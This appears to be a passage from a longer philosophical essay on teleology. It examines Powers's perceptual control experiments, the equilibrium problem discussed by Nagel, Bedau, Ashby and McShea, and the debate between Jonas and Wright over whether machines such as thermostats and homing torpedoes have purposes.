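A practiced subject held a handle that pivoted near the elbow and watched the cursor move over a grid of dots. Each run lasted about a minute. The computer generated the disturbance from random numbers and smoothed it so that it swung no faster than about once every five seconds. Subjects could not see the disturbance or feel it in the handle. Powers had originally used regular waves but switched after a critic suggested that people were memorizing them.

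Subjects who were asked to keep the cursor level with the center let it stray by only about 2 percent of its full range, and the handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. The handle's correlation with the disturbance was normally above 0.99, while its correlation with the cursor was normally below 0.1. The disturbance could reach the subjects only through the cursor, yet their hand movements seemed unrelated to the cursor. Powers concluded that the ordinary methods of experimental psychology fail for such systems, because a researcher looking for the causes of the hand's movements would discard the cursor as irrelevant.

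This overstates a good point. Powers notes that his subjects behaved roughly as if the handle's position followed the accumulated error, which means that they moved the handle at a speed proportional to the present error. The error is therefore related to the handle's speed, and over a long run the speed of something that wanders back and forth has no correlation with its position. A researcher who compared the cursor with the handle's speed should find the connection, but Powers was right that the most obvious analysis would miss it.

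His other experiments bear more directly on absent goals. He asked subjects to hold the cursor at "some other position" of their own choosing, and they did so just as accurately, although nothing on the screen marked the chosen place. He also asked them to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. At first the handle moved in the same rhythm, but once the disturbance began, its movements became irregular while the cursor kept its rhythm. In another version the computer distorted the handle's effect, so that the same movement shifted the cursor more in some places than in others. Most subjects noticed nothing, and their hands compensated for the distortion as the equations predict.

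Powers then showed four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. He told subjects to pick one and hold it steady, and they did while the other three wandered. When he asked them to keep some other aspect of the display constant, many were baffled until he gave them hints. They could then keep two cursors level with each other, three in a straight line, or three at a fixed angle. Powers counted sixteen such possibilities, of which a subject could control only one at a time. The screen and the handle were the same in every case, so the subject must have determined which aspect was kept constant.

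### Finding a goal by disturbing it

Powers's method is a practical way to discover which of several possible goals a subject is pursuing. The investigator guesses what the subject might be controlling and calculates how much it would vary if the subject's actions did not tend to cancel the disturbances. If the disturbance and the handle would each move a cursor by about 10 units on average, and their movements are unrelated, the cursor should move by about 14. If it moves by only 2, the subject is holding it steady, but if it moves by about 14, the subject is not, even if the cursor passes through some striking position along the way.

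The investigator must also check that the subject senses the quantity in question. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it. Covering any of the other cursors made no difference. This check is needed because two quantities often vary together. A driver who keeps a car's speed steady also keeps its wheels turning at a steady rate, and an investigator could learn which of the two the driver is controlling only by interfering with what the driver can see or hear.

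Unlike the 1943 definition, the method lets an investigator propose an interpretation and find out that it is wrong. But the investigator has to come up with the interpretations, so someone who never thought of the angle between three cursors would not test for it.

### Criticisms and later tests

The results of the simplest experiment would not have surprised an engineer, because Duane McRuer and others had described human tracking as a feedback loop in the 1960s, with formulas that covered much faster movements. Powers chose slow disturbances so that he could ignore delays, which limits what his results show. At higher speeds, the evidence favors the view that people make some prediction of where their own hand is, and his equations don't include this. His theory can allow for the patient IW, who turned a wrist he could not feel, because Powers had warned against assuming that every example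 of behavior involves control.

Powers was less successful in applying the equations to animals that press a lever for food. If an animal controls its rate of eating, it will press twice as fast when each pellet requires twice as many presses, and it will press less when given free pellets. Both happen within limits. But as the number of presses per pellet rises, animals generally accept less food, a little less at first and then much less. Behavioral economists such as Steven Hursh describe this as a demand curve, like that of a shopper facing higher prices. Powers conceded in a footnote that extreme schedules would cause trouble. A single fixed reference for food does not seem to be enough to explain this behavior, since the animal weighs food against effort.

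In *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* (2003), the psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke objected that people do more than reduce errors. A runner who achieves a target time often sets a harder one, creating a gap where there was none. Powers's theory can account for this because it arranges control systems in levels, and higher systems act by changing the references of lower ones. The runner's new target might serve a wish to keep improving. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can always explain an increased error by proposing a higher goal.

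Later studies have tested Powers's theory mainly in the kind of task he used. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking*, Parker and colleagues (2017) had twenty adults follow a moving target and fitted Powers's model to each of them, including a reference value, which need not be exactly on the target. A week later, each person's model still simulated their tracking better than the other participants' models did. This is good evidence that the fitted values describe something stable about people, but not much evidence for Powers's theory over rival feedback theories, because the study compared individuals and not theories. In a 2020 review of such research, Parker and colleagues found support for the model but noted that the studies had covered a narrow range of tracking conditions.

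### What an inner goal costs

In Powers's mathematics, a goal inside the system conflicts less than one might expect with Rosenblueth and Wiener's rule of judging purpose by the act alone. The goal, or reference, is the value at which the cursor stays when nothing disturbs it. Powers measured it from outside at the start of each run, assuming nothing about how the subject worked.

But an investigator can measure a reference in this way only if the system reaches it. When the cardboard covered the cursor, the cursor wandered, so by Powers's test it was no longer a controlled quantity, though the subject presumably still meant to hold it steady. The dog in the cave would fail the test too, because its pawing keeps nothing constant. With Powers's test, as with Braithwaite's, an investigator can therefore identify a goal only where there is some success. Powers's theory covers failure by means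 of the inner signal, which an investigator using the test does not observe.

An investigator can work around this by opening the door on other days. If the dog always leaves, the investigator can reasonably infer that the same inner state causes the pawing when the door stays shut. But this inference depends on having seen the dog succeed. Nobody has seen an alchemist find the philosopher's stone, so we ask him or read his notebooks to learn what he is looking for.

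Another question is why an inner state stands for one goal and not another. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 1979 that a feedback system contains a representation of its goal, as a thermostat does in the position of its dial. In *Teleology*, Tugby raises the objection that only organisms, and perhaps complex computers, can literally represent anything. A representation can be about something that does not exist, and it is hard to believe that a thermostat has states of that kind.

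A thermostat can be set to 40 degrees in a house that the furnace cannot heat above 25. The setting still corresponds to the temperature at which the furnace would switch off, though the room never reaches it. In this thin sense, a simple device without a mind can have an absent goal.

This sense of "goal" is inadequate for harder cases. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20 keeps the room at 18. Its owner thinks it is failing to reach 20, but an investigator who disturbed the temperature would conclude that it was successfully holding 18. Powers could say that the thermostat controls its own reading, which is at 20, as it should be. But a driver with a faulty speedometer is trying to keep to the speed limit, not just to keep the needle at 65, and he will slow down if he learns that the speedometer reads too low.

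The alchemist's case is worse because anything that passes his test for the stone would end his search, and a clever fake might pass. He was not looking for a fake, so the condition that would end his search differs from what he was searching for. The cat has a simpler version of the problem if it will pounce on a toy. A comparator can explain why the search continues and when it would stop, but not why the standard represents the stone, or mice, rather than whatever happens to match it. That may depend on how the standard came about, or on what the alchemist and the cat would do once they discovered the mistake, and neither of these is part of the feedback loop.

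## Does everything that settles into a steady state have a goal?

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side, and does so again after any push too weak to throw it out. Philosophers call a system plastic when it reaches the same end from different starting points, and persistent when it returns toward that end after a disturbance. Plasticity and persistence look like signs of a goal in a woodpecker hunting for grubs or a homing torpedo, but the marble has both too, and nobody thinks it wants to be at the bottom. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), the philosopher Mark Bedau uses the name "equilibrium problem" for the search for a condition that excludes the marble and keeps the woodpecker.

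### Jonas's clock, planet and magnet

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), Hans Jonas raised this problem against the 1943 paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues had called the clock purposeless because its movement has no specific final condition. Jonas answered that it has one, since every clock runs down. Rózsahegyi argues that the hour at which a clock stops does not help explain how it ran. This does not answer Jonas, because the running down does explain a good deal about how the clock ran, since the unwinding spring drives the hands.

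Clocks are only one case. Energy tends to spread out until no more of it can do work, and entropy measures how far it has spread. If the last state of a process is its goal, then everything has maximum entropy as its goal.

A cooling cup of tea can behave much like a system with feedback. Suppose the tea is at 80 degrees in a room at 20, and the difference halves every ten minutes. The difference runs 60, 30, 15, 7.5, the same pattern as a pursuer that removes half of its error at each step. If someone reheats the tea or drops ice into it, the difference shrinks in the same way from its new value. The arithmetic of error correction is therefore not enough to distinguish a thermostat from a cooling drink.

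The 1943 requirement that purposeful behavior be active doesn't exclude the clock or the tea, since the clock's own spring moves its hands and the tea's own heat warms the room. The requirement works better for excluding a planet orbiting the sun, another of Jonas's cases. The planet keeps a definite relation in space to another object, as the definition of a goal requires, but it coasts and uses no energy to stay in its orbit. It also lacks persistence, because if a passing body pulls it off its path, it moves into a different orbit and does not return to the old one.

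Jonas also compared a torpedo that a magnet pulls toward a ship with one that steers by a signal. The 1943 scheme distinguishes the two by classing the first as passive, because the magnet supplies the energy. But Rosenblueth and Wiener could no longer use this defense, against Jonas or against Taylor's towed torpedo, once they counted a compass needle as purposeful, since the needle is passive too.

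The remaining difference is between a signal and a pull, which also separates the homing torpedo from the towed one. In the tea, the temperature difference itself drives the heat out, and there is no separate supply of energy for it to control. The same distinction rules out the clock and the magnet. But only the 1943 definition of teleological behavior requires signals from the goal; the definition of purpose does not. Jonas's examples therefore seriously weaken the account of "purposeful" behavior and do much less to weaken that of "teleological" behavior. He denied that a signal gave even the homing torpedo a purpose, but for a different reason, which concerns what it is to have an end of one's own.

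### Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel

Philosophers who liked the 1943 project tried to repair it by saying more exactly what pattern of behavior a goal requires. The most elaborate proposal is in Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which describes a relation he called directive correlation. Suppose a plane is on one of three tracks when a gunner fires, and the track determines whether it will be 200, 400 or 600 meters along a line when the shell arrives. A gun that always fires at 400 hits on only one track. If the gunner aims at 200, 400 or 600 to suit the track, the positions of the shell and the plane are directively correlated with respect to a hit. In general, an earlier circumstance (here the track) affects both the surroundings and the response, and the two effects fit together to produce the same outcome over a range of such circumstances.

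Sommerhoff also required that the response and the surroundings be independent, so that the laws of nature do not guarantee that they fit. The laws of mechanics allow a gun to fire at 200 when the plane is heading for 600. But in a given bowl, the left slope cannot push a marble further left. Because the marble cannot respond wrongly, its return to the bottom is not directive correlation.

Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) has a simpler test. He called all the sets of conditions under which a system would reach a given end its variancy, and he counted behavior as plastic if the variancy has more than one member. This test doesn't exclude systems that merely settle into equilibrium. Water flowing downhill meets it, because the water reaches the lake whether it passes to the left or the right of a boulder.

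*Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception* quotes an old example from William James that shows a more demanding kind of plasticity. Air bubbles rising under an upturned jar of water press against the glass forever, but a frog that needs air explores, swims down again, and finds its way round the brim. The bubbles cannot move away from the surface in order to reach it. A marble in a bowl cannot make such a detour either, and if it lands in a dent halfway up the side, it stays there. Detours are good evidence of a goal, but they are not a reliable general test. The marble has no goal, yet it will get out of the dent and down to the bottom if someone keeps shaking the bowl. A simple homing torpedo does have a goal, yet it would run straight into a sandbank between it and the ship.

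Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, combined these ideas in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He required a goal-directed system to be persistent and its variables to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. His standard example is the water in the blood, which mammals keep at about 90 percent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and no law of nature fixes how fast the muscles must work when the kidneys work at a given rate. Suppes's review of *Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* uses the same example.

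Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes Nagel on the physics before Newton, which treated the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed because each thing was moving to its natural place. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would also have counted as goal-directed. Later physics stopped classifying such motions this way. Nagel thought it an open question whether the line between goal-directed processes and others "invariably has an identifiable objective basis" or depends on what we know and how we look.

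In his 1977 lectures Nagel also considered the biologist Ernst Mayr's proposal that a process is goal-directed when a program, such as the one in the genes, controls it. Nagel objected that a program also controls the knee-jerk reflex, which isn't goal-directed because it lacks persistence. Suppes agreed with him in the review, because we attribute goals to behavior without being able to look at any program inside. The 1943 paper likewise judged purpose by behavior. Without an appeal to programs, the requirement that the variables be independent has to distinguish goal-directed systems from others that settle into a steady state.

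### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau asked which variables Nagel meant. He found five readings of the condition and tested each against systems that are obviously goal-directed or obviously not. The table gives the results. "In" means a system counts as goal-directed.

| What the system must have, besides plasticity and persistence | Marble in a bowl | Rubber and balloon pendulums | Magnetic pendulum | Kidneys and muscles |
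|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more independent variables of any kind | out | in | in | in |
| Two or more independent restoring forces | out | out | in | in |
| Independent restoring forces that are coordinated | out | out | out | out |
| Restoring forces independent of the disturbing ones | out | out | out | out |
| The same, leaving aside any balance the system itself brings about | in | in | in | in |

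The bob of the rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the local temperature. The balloon pendulum hangs below a balloon, so the gravity acting on it weakens slightly as the balloon rises and strengthens as it sinks. Each has a second variable that can't be worked out from the first, yet neither has a goal any more than an ordinary pendulum does. Air resistance or wear gives almost every real pendulum an extra independent variable, so the first reading excludes only the ideal pendulums of textbooks.

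In both of these, gravity alone brings the bob back, whereas the kidneys and muscles are two separate means of restoring the balance. Bedau therefore put a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob. Two independent forces now restore the bob, but the pendulum still has no goal. Requiring the two forces to work together would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood.

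The fourth reading instead requires the disturbance and the response to it to be independent. When a steady wind holds a one-kilogram bob ten degrees from the vertical, the wind pushes it outward along its arc with about 1.7 newtons and gravity pulls it back with the same force. The two forces are not independent, so the pendulum fails. Unfortunately, a healthy body fails in the same way, because good regulation consists in matching the disturbance. If someone drinks half a liter of water more than the body needs, the kidneys remove about half a liter.

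Nagel revised his account in 1977 to meet this difficulty. He argued that the balance does not count against a system if the system itself brings it about. For example, when a steam engine's governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, and only the linkage makes the two correspond. In a pendulum, he thought, the laws of nature alone make the forces correspond. Bedau replied that if a bowl holding a marble is shattered, the marble no longer meets a restoring force to match each push, so the balance in that system also depends on structure.

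The shattered bowl defeats the condition as Nagel worded it, but shattering the bowl differs from unhitching the governor. Unhitching the governor leaves an engine that can run at any speed and arms that can take any position. Cutting the wire in a thermostat likewise leaves a room that can be at any temperature and a furnace that can be on or off. Shattering the bowl leaves nothing that could push the marble back, because the bowl was both the connection and the source of the push. Nagel could therefore have required a link that can be cut while the things on either side of it keep working. This would exclude the marble, all three pendulums and the torpedo that Taylor's ship pulled in on a rope, and would include the kidneys, the governor and the homing torpedo.

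Nagel's definition would still include too much. When rabbits multiply, foxes multiply too, and then there are fewer rabbits. If a fence separated them, the two populations could vary independently. In some woods the numbers settle down after a disturbance, but nobody supposes that the wood aims at a particular number of rabbits. Nagel would have to accept the wood as goal-directed or find yet another condition.

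Bedau considers one more condition, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. To refute it, he describes a contrived pendulum. It hangs from the bob of another pendulum in a chamber without gravity, a generator at a distant waterfall powers its electromagnet, and the length of its rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connections are now very indirect, but the pendulum has no more of a goal than before.

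Bedau's example is a good argument against the idea that complexity alone gives a system a goal. But the traffic on the bridge does not depend on where the bob is, so the added machinery does not create a feedback loop. Suppose someone instead fits an ordinary pendulum with a photocell that detects its angle and a motor that keeps the bob 20 degrees to the left of vertical. This is a smaller change than Bedau's, but most people would find it much more natural to say that the device is holding the bob at 20 degrees.

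In *Goal-directedness*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn write that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, while a goal-directed one must intervene to hold a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium. Holding such a state is a weak test by itself, since the bottom of the bowl would not be an equilibrium without the bowl. Effort distinguishes the motor from the bowl, because the bowl pushes at right angles to the marble's path and so spends no energy, whereas the motor has to keep pulling. But this test would also count a whirlpool in an emptying bath as goal-directed, since it draws on a supply of energy and keeps its shape only while water flows through it.

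Bedau says little about feedback. He says in a note that similar conclusions apply to accounts that explain goals by internal causes, including the 1943 paper, but his pendulum examples test only accounts based on outward behavior. The case against negative feedback as the missing ingredient therefore has to rest on his positive proposal.

### Is value the missing element?

Bedau proposes that equilibrium systems have no goals when their behavior has no value to anything. Water running downhill need not benefit anyone, whereas the woodpecker's search benefits the woodpecker and the governor benefits the people who use the engine.

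He supports this with two imagined cases in which the marble is useful. In one, a creature keeps its balance using a marble-like body in a bowl-like organ. (Crayfish have something similar, a small chamber in which grains rest on sensory hairs.) In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. The marble rolls exactly as it did before, but now it has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Bedau argues that being part of a larger system is not enough to explain the change, since a marble in a bowl could be part of a complicated solar system that has no goals.

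Water is good for a plant in the sense that it promotes the plant's own interests, such as surviving and flourishing, whatever anyone else may want. The plant need not take an interest in water. A whirlpool also needs water to continue, but Bedau denies that water is good for it, because a whirlpool is not the kind of thing that can be better or worse off. He adds in a note that value is necessary but not sufficient for a goal, and that the value need not be actual. It may be enough that a suitable person believed or intended the behavior to be valuable.

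These qualifications matter because many things have value without having a goal. If nuclear fusion in the sun's core speeds up, the core heats and expands, the expansion cools it, and fusion slows again. The sun persists, supplies its own energy and is good for every plant on Earth, but it does not shine steadily for their sake. Bedau can say that value must play an "appropriate role", but until he says which role, his account lacks the condition that would exclude cases like the sun.

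Goals without value are a harder problem for Bedau. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for cocaine and neglects its food is persistently pursuing something, though it is ruining itself. Bedau's note about mistaken people doesn't cover the rat. He could answer that the mechanism is usually good for rats, just as he says the marble organ works "under normal conditions", but then the value lies in the mechanism's usual effects and not in the behavior whose goal we wanted to explain.

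The best reply to him is that his main example changes value and control together. A creature with a marble organ benefits from the marble, but it also senses where the marble is and moves its legs accordingly, which is a feedback loop. The people with the measuring instrument look at the marble and act on what they see. In the solar system, nothing responds to the marble. Both cases with value have control and the case without value has none, so the comparison cannot show which of the two brings in the goal.

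Separating the two views would take a case of control that is good for nobody. Suppose a storm in a scrapyard assembled the pendulum with the photocell and the motor, and it holds its bob at 20 degrees until the battery dies. Bedau must say that this device has no goal, while anyone who thinks feedback is enough must say that it has one. Intuitions about it are probably too uncertain to decide the matter, but they favor Bedau much less clearly than intuitions about a marble do.

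Others accept that goals need norms, standards by which behavior can go right or wrong, and try to derive the norms from how the system works. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground them in self-maintenance and treat goals as attractors, states toward which an organism's sensing and moving tend for a time. On this view Bedau was right that goals involve value but wrong to think value lay beyond a theory of systems, because what keeps an organism going is good for it. A candle flame, however, also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, so the equilibrium problem becomes the question of which steady states have interests. Bedau's line between plants and whirlpools faces the same question, and he says that explaining the distinction would require a full theory of value.

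### Ashby accepts the marble

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, did not need such a distinction, because he identified goal-seeking with stability. In the preface to *Design for a Brain* (1952), he compares behavior to natural selection. Just as the successful members of a species tend to replace the unsuccessful, because the dead cannot breed, stable patterns of behavior in the nervous system tend to replace unstable ones, because unstable ones tend to destroy themselves.

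He built a machine, the homeostat, to show this. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the other three. If a magnet swung too far from the center, a switch changed its unit's connections to another setting chosen at random. If the magnet swung out again, the switch changed the setting again. Sooner or later the machine reached a setting at which all four magnets stayed near the center, and it remained there because nothing triggered the switches any more. An observer could easily describe the machine as looking for a way to keep its magnets centered. Unlike a marble, which has only one bowl, the homeostat in effect keeps changing the shape of its bowl until one holds it.

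Ashby's position has the advantage of needing no extra condition, but it has many consequences that are hard to accept. Bedau objects that if nearly every physical process has a goal, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and that a faulty system is often perfectly stable in its faulty state. One of Ashby's own examples is causalgia, a severe pain that can follow a nerve injury. Signals leak from outgoing fibers into incoming ones and return, forming a loop that can settle at either almost no activity or the maximum. Maximal pain is therefore one of its stable states and, on a plain reading of Ashby's view, one of its goals. A dead animal at room temperature is also more stable than a live one, so his view makes death the goal of life, much as Jonas had made running down the goal of the clock.

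Ashby avoided some of these cases by singling out "essential variables", which an organism must keep within bounds to survive. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of human body temperature, with a range of roughly 35 to 40 degrees. Behavior is then adaptive if it is stable within those bounds, which excludes the corpse, and can exclude the pain if it endangers survival. But this definition requires more than stability, because somebody has to say which variables are essential, and "essential to survival" comes close to Bedau's "good for the organism". Ashby could insist that no value is involved, only the fact that whatever fails to keep these variables in range disappears, but the definition would then include the candle flame.

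Stability is also less universal than Ashby supposed. He argued that if a system forms local equilibria, they will resist disturbance, and their parts will appear to work together to defend themselves. The notes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* object that systems need not reach equilibrium, and suggest replacing "equilibrium" with the broader "attractor", which can be a repeating cycle, like a heartbeat, or something less regular. This change preserves much of the theory and means that more things count as having goals.

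### Direction from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock also count the marble in a bowl as goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. They count other systems as goal-directed to higher degrees. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) hold that a thing behaves persistently and plastically because it lies inside a larger structure, which they call a field. A sea turtle returns to the beach where it hatched by using the earth's magnetic field, which surrounds it wherever it strays. A field can also be solid, like the bank of a lake, which leads rain down into the water from every side. The bowl is a field for the marble in the same way.

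Babcock and McShea take their evidence mostly from biology. If experimenters cut the head and tail off a flatworm and alter the electrical pattern in the remaining piece, it can grow back with a head at each end. If they cut it again, it regrows two heads, although its genes are unchanged. Babcock and McShea conclude that the body-wide electrical field guides the cells. Dung beetles roll their balls away from the dung pile in straight lines at night, which keeps them from circling back to rivals who might steal the ball. When researchers fitted the beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way. The researchers found that they had been steering by the Milky Way.

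Caribou are a less obvious case, since mosquitoes often drive the herds and are much smaller than caribou. Babcock and McShea reply that the mosquitoes of the Alaskan arctic together weigh about 96 million pounds at their peak and can take up to 300 milliliters of blood a day from one animal. A herd moves within this population toward areas with fewer mosquitoes, as a cell within a chemical gradient moves toward lower concentrations.

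The theory has an attractive answer to the old puzzle of how a future goal can guide present behavior. The guidance comes from a field that surrounds the object in the present. The theory also explains why an object needs some freedom in order to return. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that persistence and plasticity arise when an object is partly free and partly under direction. A marble stuck to the bottom of the bowl never returns because it isn't free to stray, and a marble on a flat table can stray but has nothing to direct it back.

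On this view, Jonas's two torpedoes differ only in degree. McShea, in *Recent Research*, says that the target ship's sound field directs the homing torpedo, and a magnet also has a field. The torpedo on a rope presumably counts as goal-directed to some degree too. McShea and Babcock accept such results because they reject any sharp division between systems that can seek and systems that cannot.

Babcock and McShea's claim that "it is always and only the field that directs" is a greater weakness in the theory than admitting too many things, and their own examples suggest it is wrong. The Milky Way lets a beetle hold a straight course, but it is above every beetle on the plain, whichever way each is going, and nothing in the sky indicates which direction leads away from the pile. Turtles from different beaches swim in the same magnetic field and return to different beaches, so something in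 each turtle must determine which beach it looks for. A homing torpedo with its wiring reversed flees from the same sound it would otherwise have followed. In these cases the field supplies information about where things are and an internal mechanism determines what the animal or machine does with it, whereas the bowl does both for the marble.

The theory also fits poorly with absent goals. Babcock and McShea include wants and intentions among the fields, but an alchemist's want is a field in a very different sense from the magnetic field around a turtle. McShea calls the application to human wants speculative, and *Purpose, Agency, and Field Theory*, a description of their project on the John Templeton Foundation's site, acknowledges that more work is needed on what counts as a directing field.

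Babcock and McShea can still account for the intuition that a marble does not want anything. In their 2024 chapter *Agency as internal control*, they argue that all agents are goal-directed but that not everything goal-directed is an agent. An agent contains fields, arranged in levels, that give it some control over what it does, and its degree of agency depends on how many there are and how deep they go. The marble has no such fields, so on this account people who say that it has no goal are noticing that it has no agency. This distinction is reasonable, but it gives the inside of the system the importance that the theory of fields had denied it. A whole beetle then differs from a marble for much the same reason that a thermostat does. The beetle and the thermostat each contain something that could have been set differently while their surroundings stayed the same.

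## Is serving a purpose the same as having one?

A thermostat has a setting, which a marble in a bowl lacks, but a person chose that setting, and the person, not the thermostat, minds the cold. Hans Jonas thought much the same about a homing torpedo. In his 1953 critique of cybernetics, he argued that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had confused serving a purpose, which any tool does, with having one. A better definition of purposeful behavior could have answered his complaint about clocks and planets but not this objection, because Jonas denied purpose even to the feedback machines that the three men had most in mind.

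### The pilot and the relay

Jonas starts with a torpedo steered by a man inside it, who watches the target ship and works the rudder. The purpose of hitting the ship is clearly the man's, not the torpedo's. Engineers then replace him with a relay that takes signals from the microphones and sends commands to the rudder, and the torpedo follows the same path. Jonas denies that the relay has taken over the man's purpose, since it is a mechanical part like the rudder. He also denies that the torpedo as a whole has acquired a purpose, since it was only an instrument with the man aboard, and removing him can hardly have given it one.

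He then considers how the pilot looks to the commander who sent him. The commander needs the torpedo to arrive, and a reliable man and a reliable relay are equally good for that, so he can treat the pilot as one more part of the weapon. The pilot still has purposes, perhaps including some that the commander would not like. The commander's description is accurate, but it covers only how he uses the pilot.

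Rosenblueth and Wiener had made almost the same substitution in their 1950 example of the car and concluded that the driver makes no important difference. Jonas argued that a torpedo follows the same path with or without a purpose on board, so the purpose cannot consist in the path. Rosenblueth and Wiener's argument depends on assuming that the automatic car's purpose was as clear as the driver's, and Jonas's depends on assuming that the relay had none.

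Jonas could defend his assumption on the ground that no part of the torpedo has a purpose, but it does not follow that the whole has none. No nerve cell in the pilot's brain wants to sink a ship. Each one fires when its inputs are strong enough, much as a relay does. If the inference were valid, the pilot would have no purpose either. Jonas could reply that a nerve cell is alive. But whatever a cell may be said to strive for, it isn't to sink ships, and the cell is made of molecules that are not alive. Somewhere in the pilot, things without purposes make up something that has them, so inspecting a torpedo's parts cannot rule out that the torpedo has a purpose.

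The example shows that a relay might do a pilot's work without having his purposes, just as an artificial hip does the work of a hip without ever aching. This is enough to block Rosenblueth and Wiener's inference from the same behavior to the same purpose. But to show that the torpedo actually lacks a purpose, Jonas has to say what the pilot has that the machine does not.

### Creatures with needs

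He answers by appealing to need. He takes the patient who spills his glass of water, and grants that the man's tremor may look just like the swinging of a badly damped machine. But the patient wants to drink and fails. When the machine swings past its target, something has gone wrong only for the people relying on it. The comparison may therefore be right about the mechanism of the tremor and still leave out what makes the tremor a failure.

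Jonas traces wanting back to metabolism. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism must keep taking in matter and energy to exist, so things around it matter to it as food or danger. Neither the torpedo nor its relay can keep itself from running down. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, takes the heart of the critique to be that cybernetics has no concept of need, concern or interest, so a feedback loop is at best necessary for purpose and never sufficient.

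A cleaning robot that drives to its charger when the battery is low does act to keep itself going. Jonas could answer that a robot with a flat battery still exists and will work again once somebody charges it, while a starved animal is gone for good. But an organism can apparently also stop and still exist, since fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, with their metabolism at a standstill, and then thaw them. Unlike the robot, though, the thawed embryo goes on to build and repair its own body out of what it takes in.

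It is also unclear how anyone knows that a simple organism has concerns. Jonas held that "life can only be known by life". He thought a perfect mathematician who knew every physical law and the position of every particle would see particles gathering and dispersing, and would have no reason to regard an animal as a single thing with a stake in continuing to exist. In his view, people can recognize that stake because they are living bodies themselves. Sachs reports that Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward call this anthropomorphism, because Jonas extends what is true of human beings to everything alive. The objection is strongest for bacteria and plants, where the only evidence of concern is that they behave in ways that keep them alive. Jonas has nevertheless remained influential. Hverven (2021) describes his view of metabolism as a central inspiration for enactivism, a movement that explains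 mind through the activity of living bodies.

Jonas also accused the cyberneticians of explaining everyone's purposes by feedback except their own. Asked why he studied feedback, a cybernetician would talk about curiosity, truth, or the good it might do. This is weak as an accusation of inconsistency. A physiologist who explains hunger by hormones can still say that he is going to lunch because he is hungry, and he exempts himself only if he denies that his hormones are involved. Wiener made no such denial about feedback. In 1960 he wrote that "human action is a feedback action" in a passage about the people who build and run machines. The charge is stronger against the rule of judging purpose by behavior alone because, as Richard Taylor had already argued, people know their own purposes without watching themselves.

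### Wright: why is it there?

The American philosopher Larry Wright looked for the difference in a thing's history. In a 1973 article, he proposed that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so the function is pumping, not making noise. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that the article had "decisively re-oriented" the debate and that much later work refined Wright's idea.

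Wright treated goals in a similar way, on a model that, according to an abstract on PhilArchive, he took from Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher and not the Richard Taylor who attacked the 1943 paper. As Koons (1998) states the account, a behavior B occurs for the sake of a goal G if two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Perry said nearly the same in 1917, and refused to call a thermostat purposive on the grounds that the furnace lights when the room is cold, whatever the result. On Wright's view, one can reply that somebody wired the thermostat to light the furnace in a cold room, and not in a hot one, because that keeps the room at the chosen temperature. The result therefore does help explain why the furnace lights, though only by way of the person who wanted it. By the same reasoning, the thermostat whose thermometer reads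 two degrees too high is failing at its goal rather than meeting a goal of a lower temperature, since nobody makes thermostats to hold rooms two degrees below the setting.

Much the same is true of the torpedo. Its rudder turns toward engine noise because engineers found that this leads it to ships. A torpedo that chases a loudspeaker therefore still has a ship as its goal and has made a mistake, whereas on Rosenblueth and Wiener's view the loudspeaker is its goal and there is no mistake.

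*Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar around it is rising, so its runs toward the sugar last longer than its runs away. No engineer designed the bacterium to do this, but on Wright's view it does so for the sake of food if its ancestors fed better that way and left more descendants that did the same. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that these bacteria also swim toward some chemicals they cannot use as food. As with the loudspeaker, Wright can call this a mistake.

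In these examples, earlier successes of the same kind explain the behavior, so the second condition does not revive the old idea of a future outcome causing the behavior that leads to it, although it may sound that way. Lowell Nissen doubts that this settles the matter. In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, he also objects that intentional human action does not fit the pattern, although Wright meant it to be the model for the rest. The man who walks for his health does so because he believes it will help. If his heart is too weak for walking, he has still walked for his health, even though the walk had no tendency to improve it. An account based on belief and desire, like Richard Taylor's, fits this case better.

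Wright's formula also counts some effects as functions that nobody would call functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that springs a leak and releases a gas that knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, so on Wright's definition that is its function. Defenders usually answer by requiring a history of selection, in which things that had the effect multiplied and things that lacked it did not. It is harder to avoid the conclusion that a homing torpedo that came together by accident, like the pendulum in the scrapyard, would have no goal. It would chase ships as well as any other, but nothing about it would be there because of its effects.

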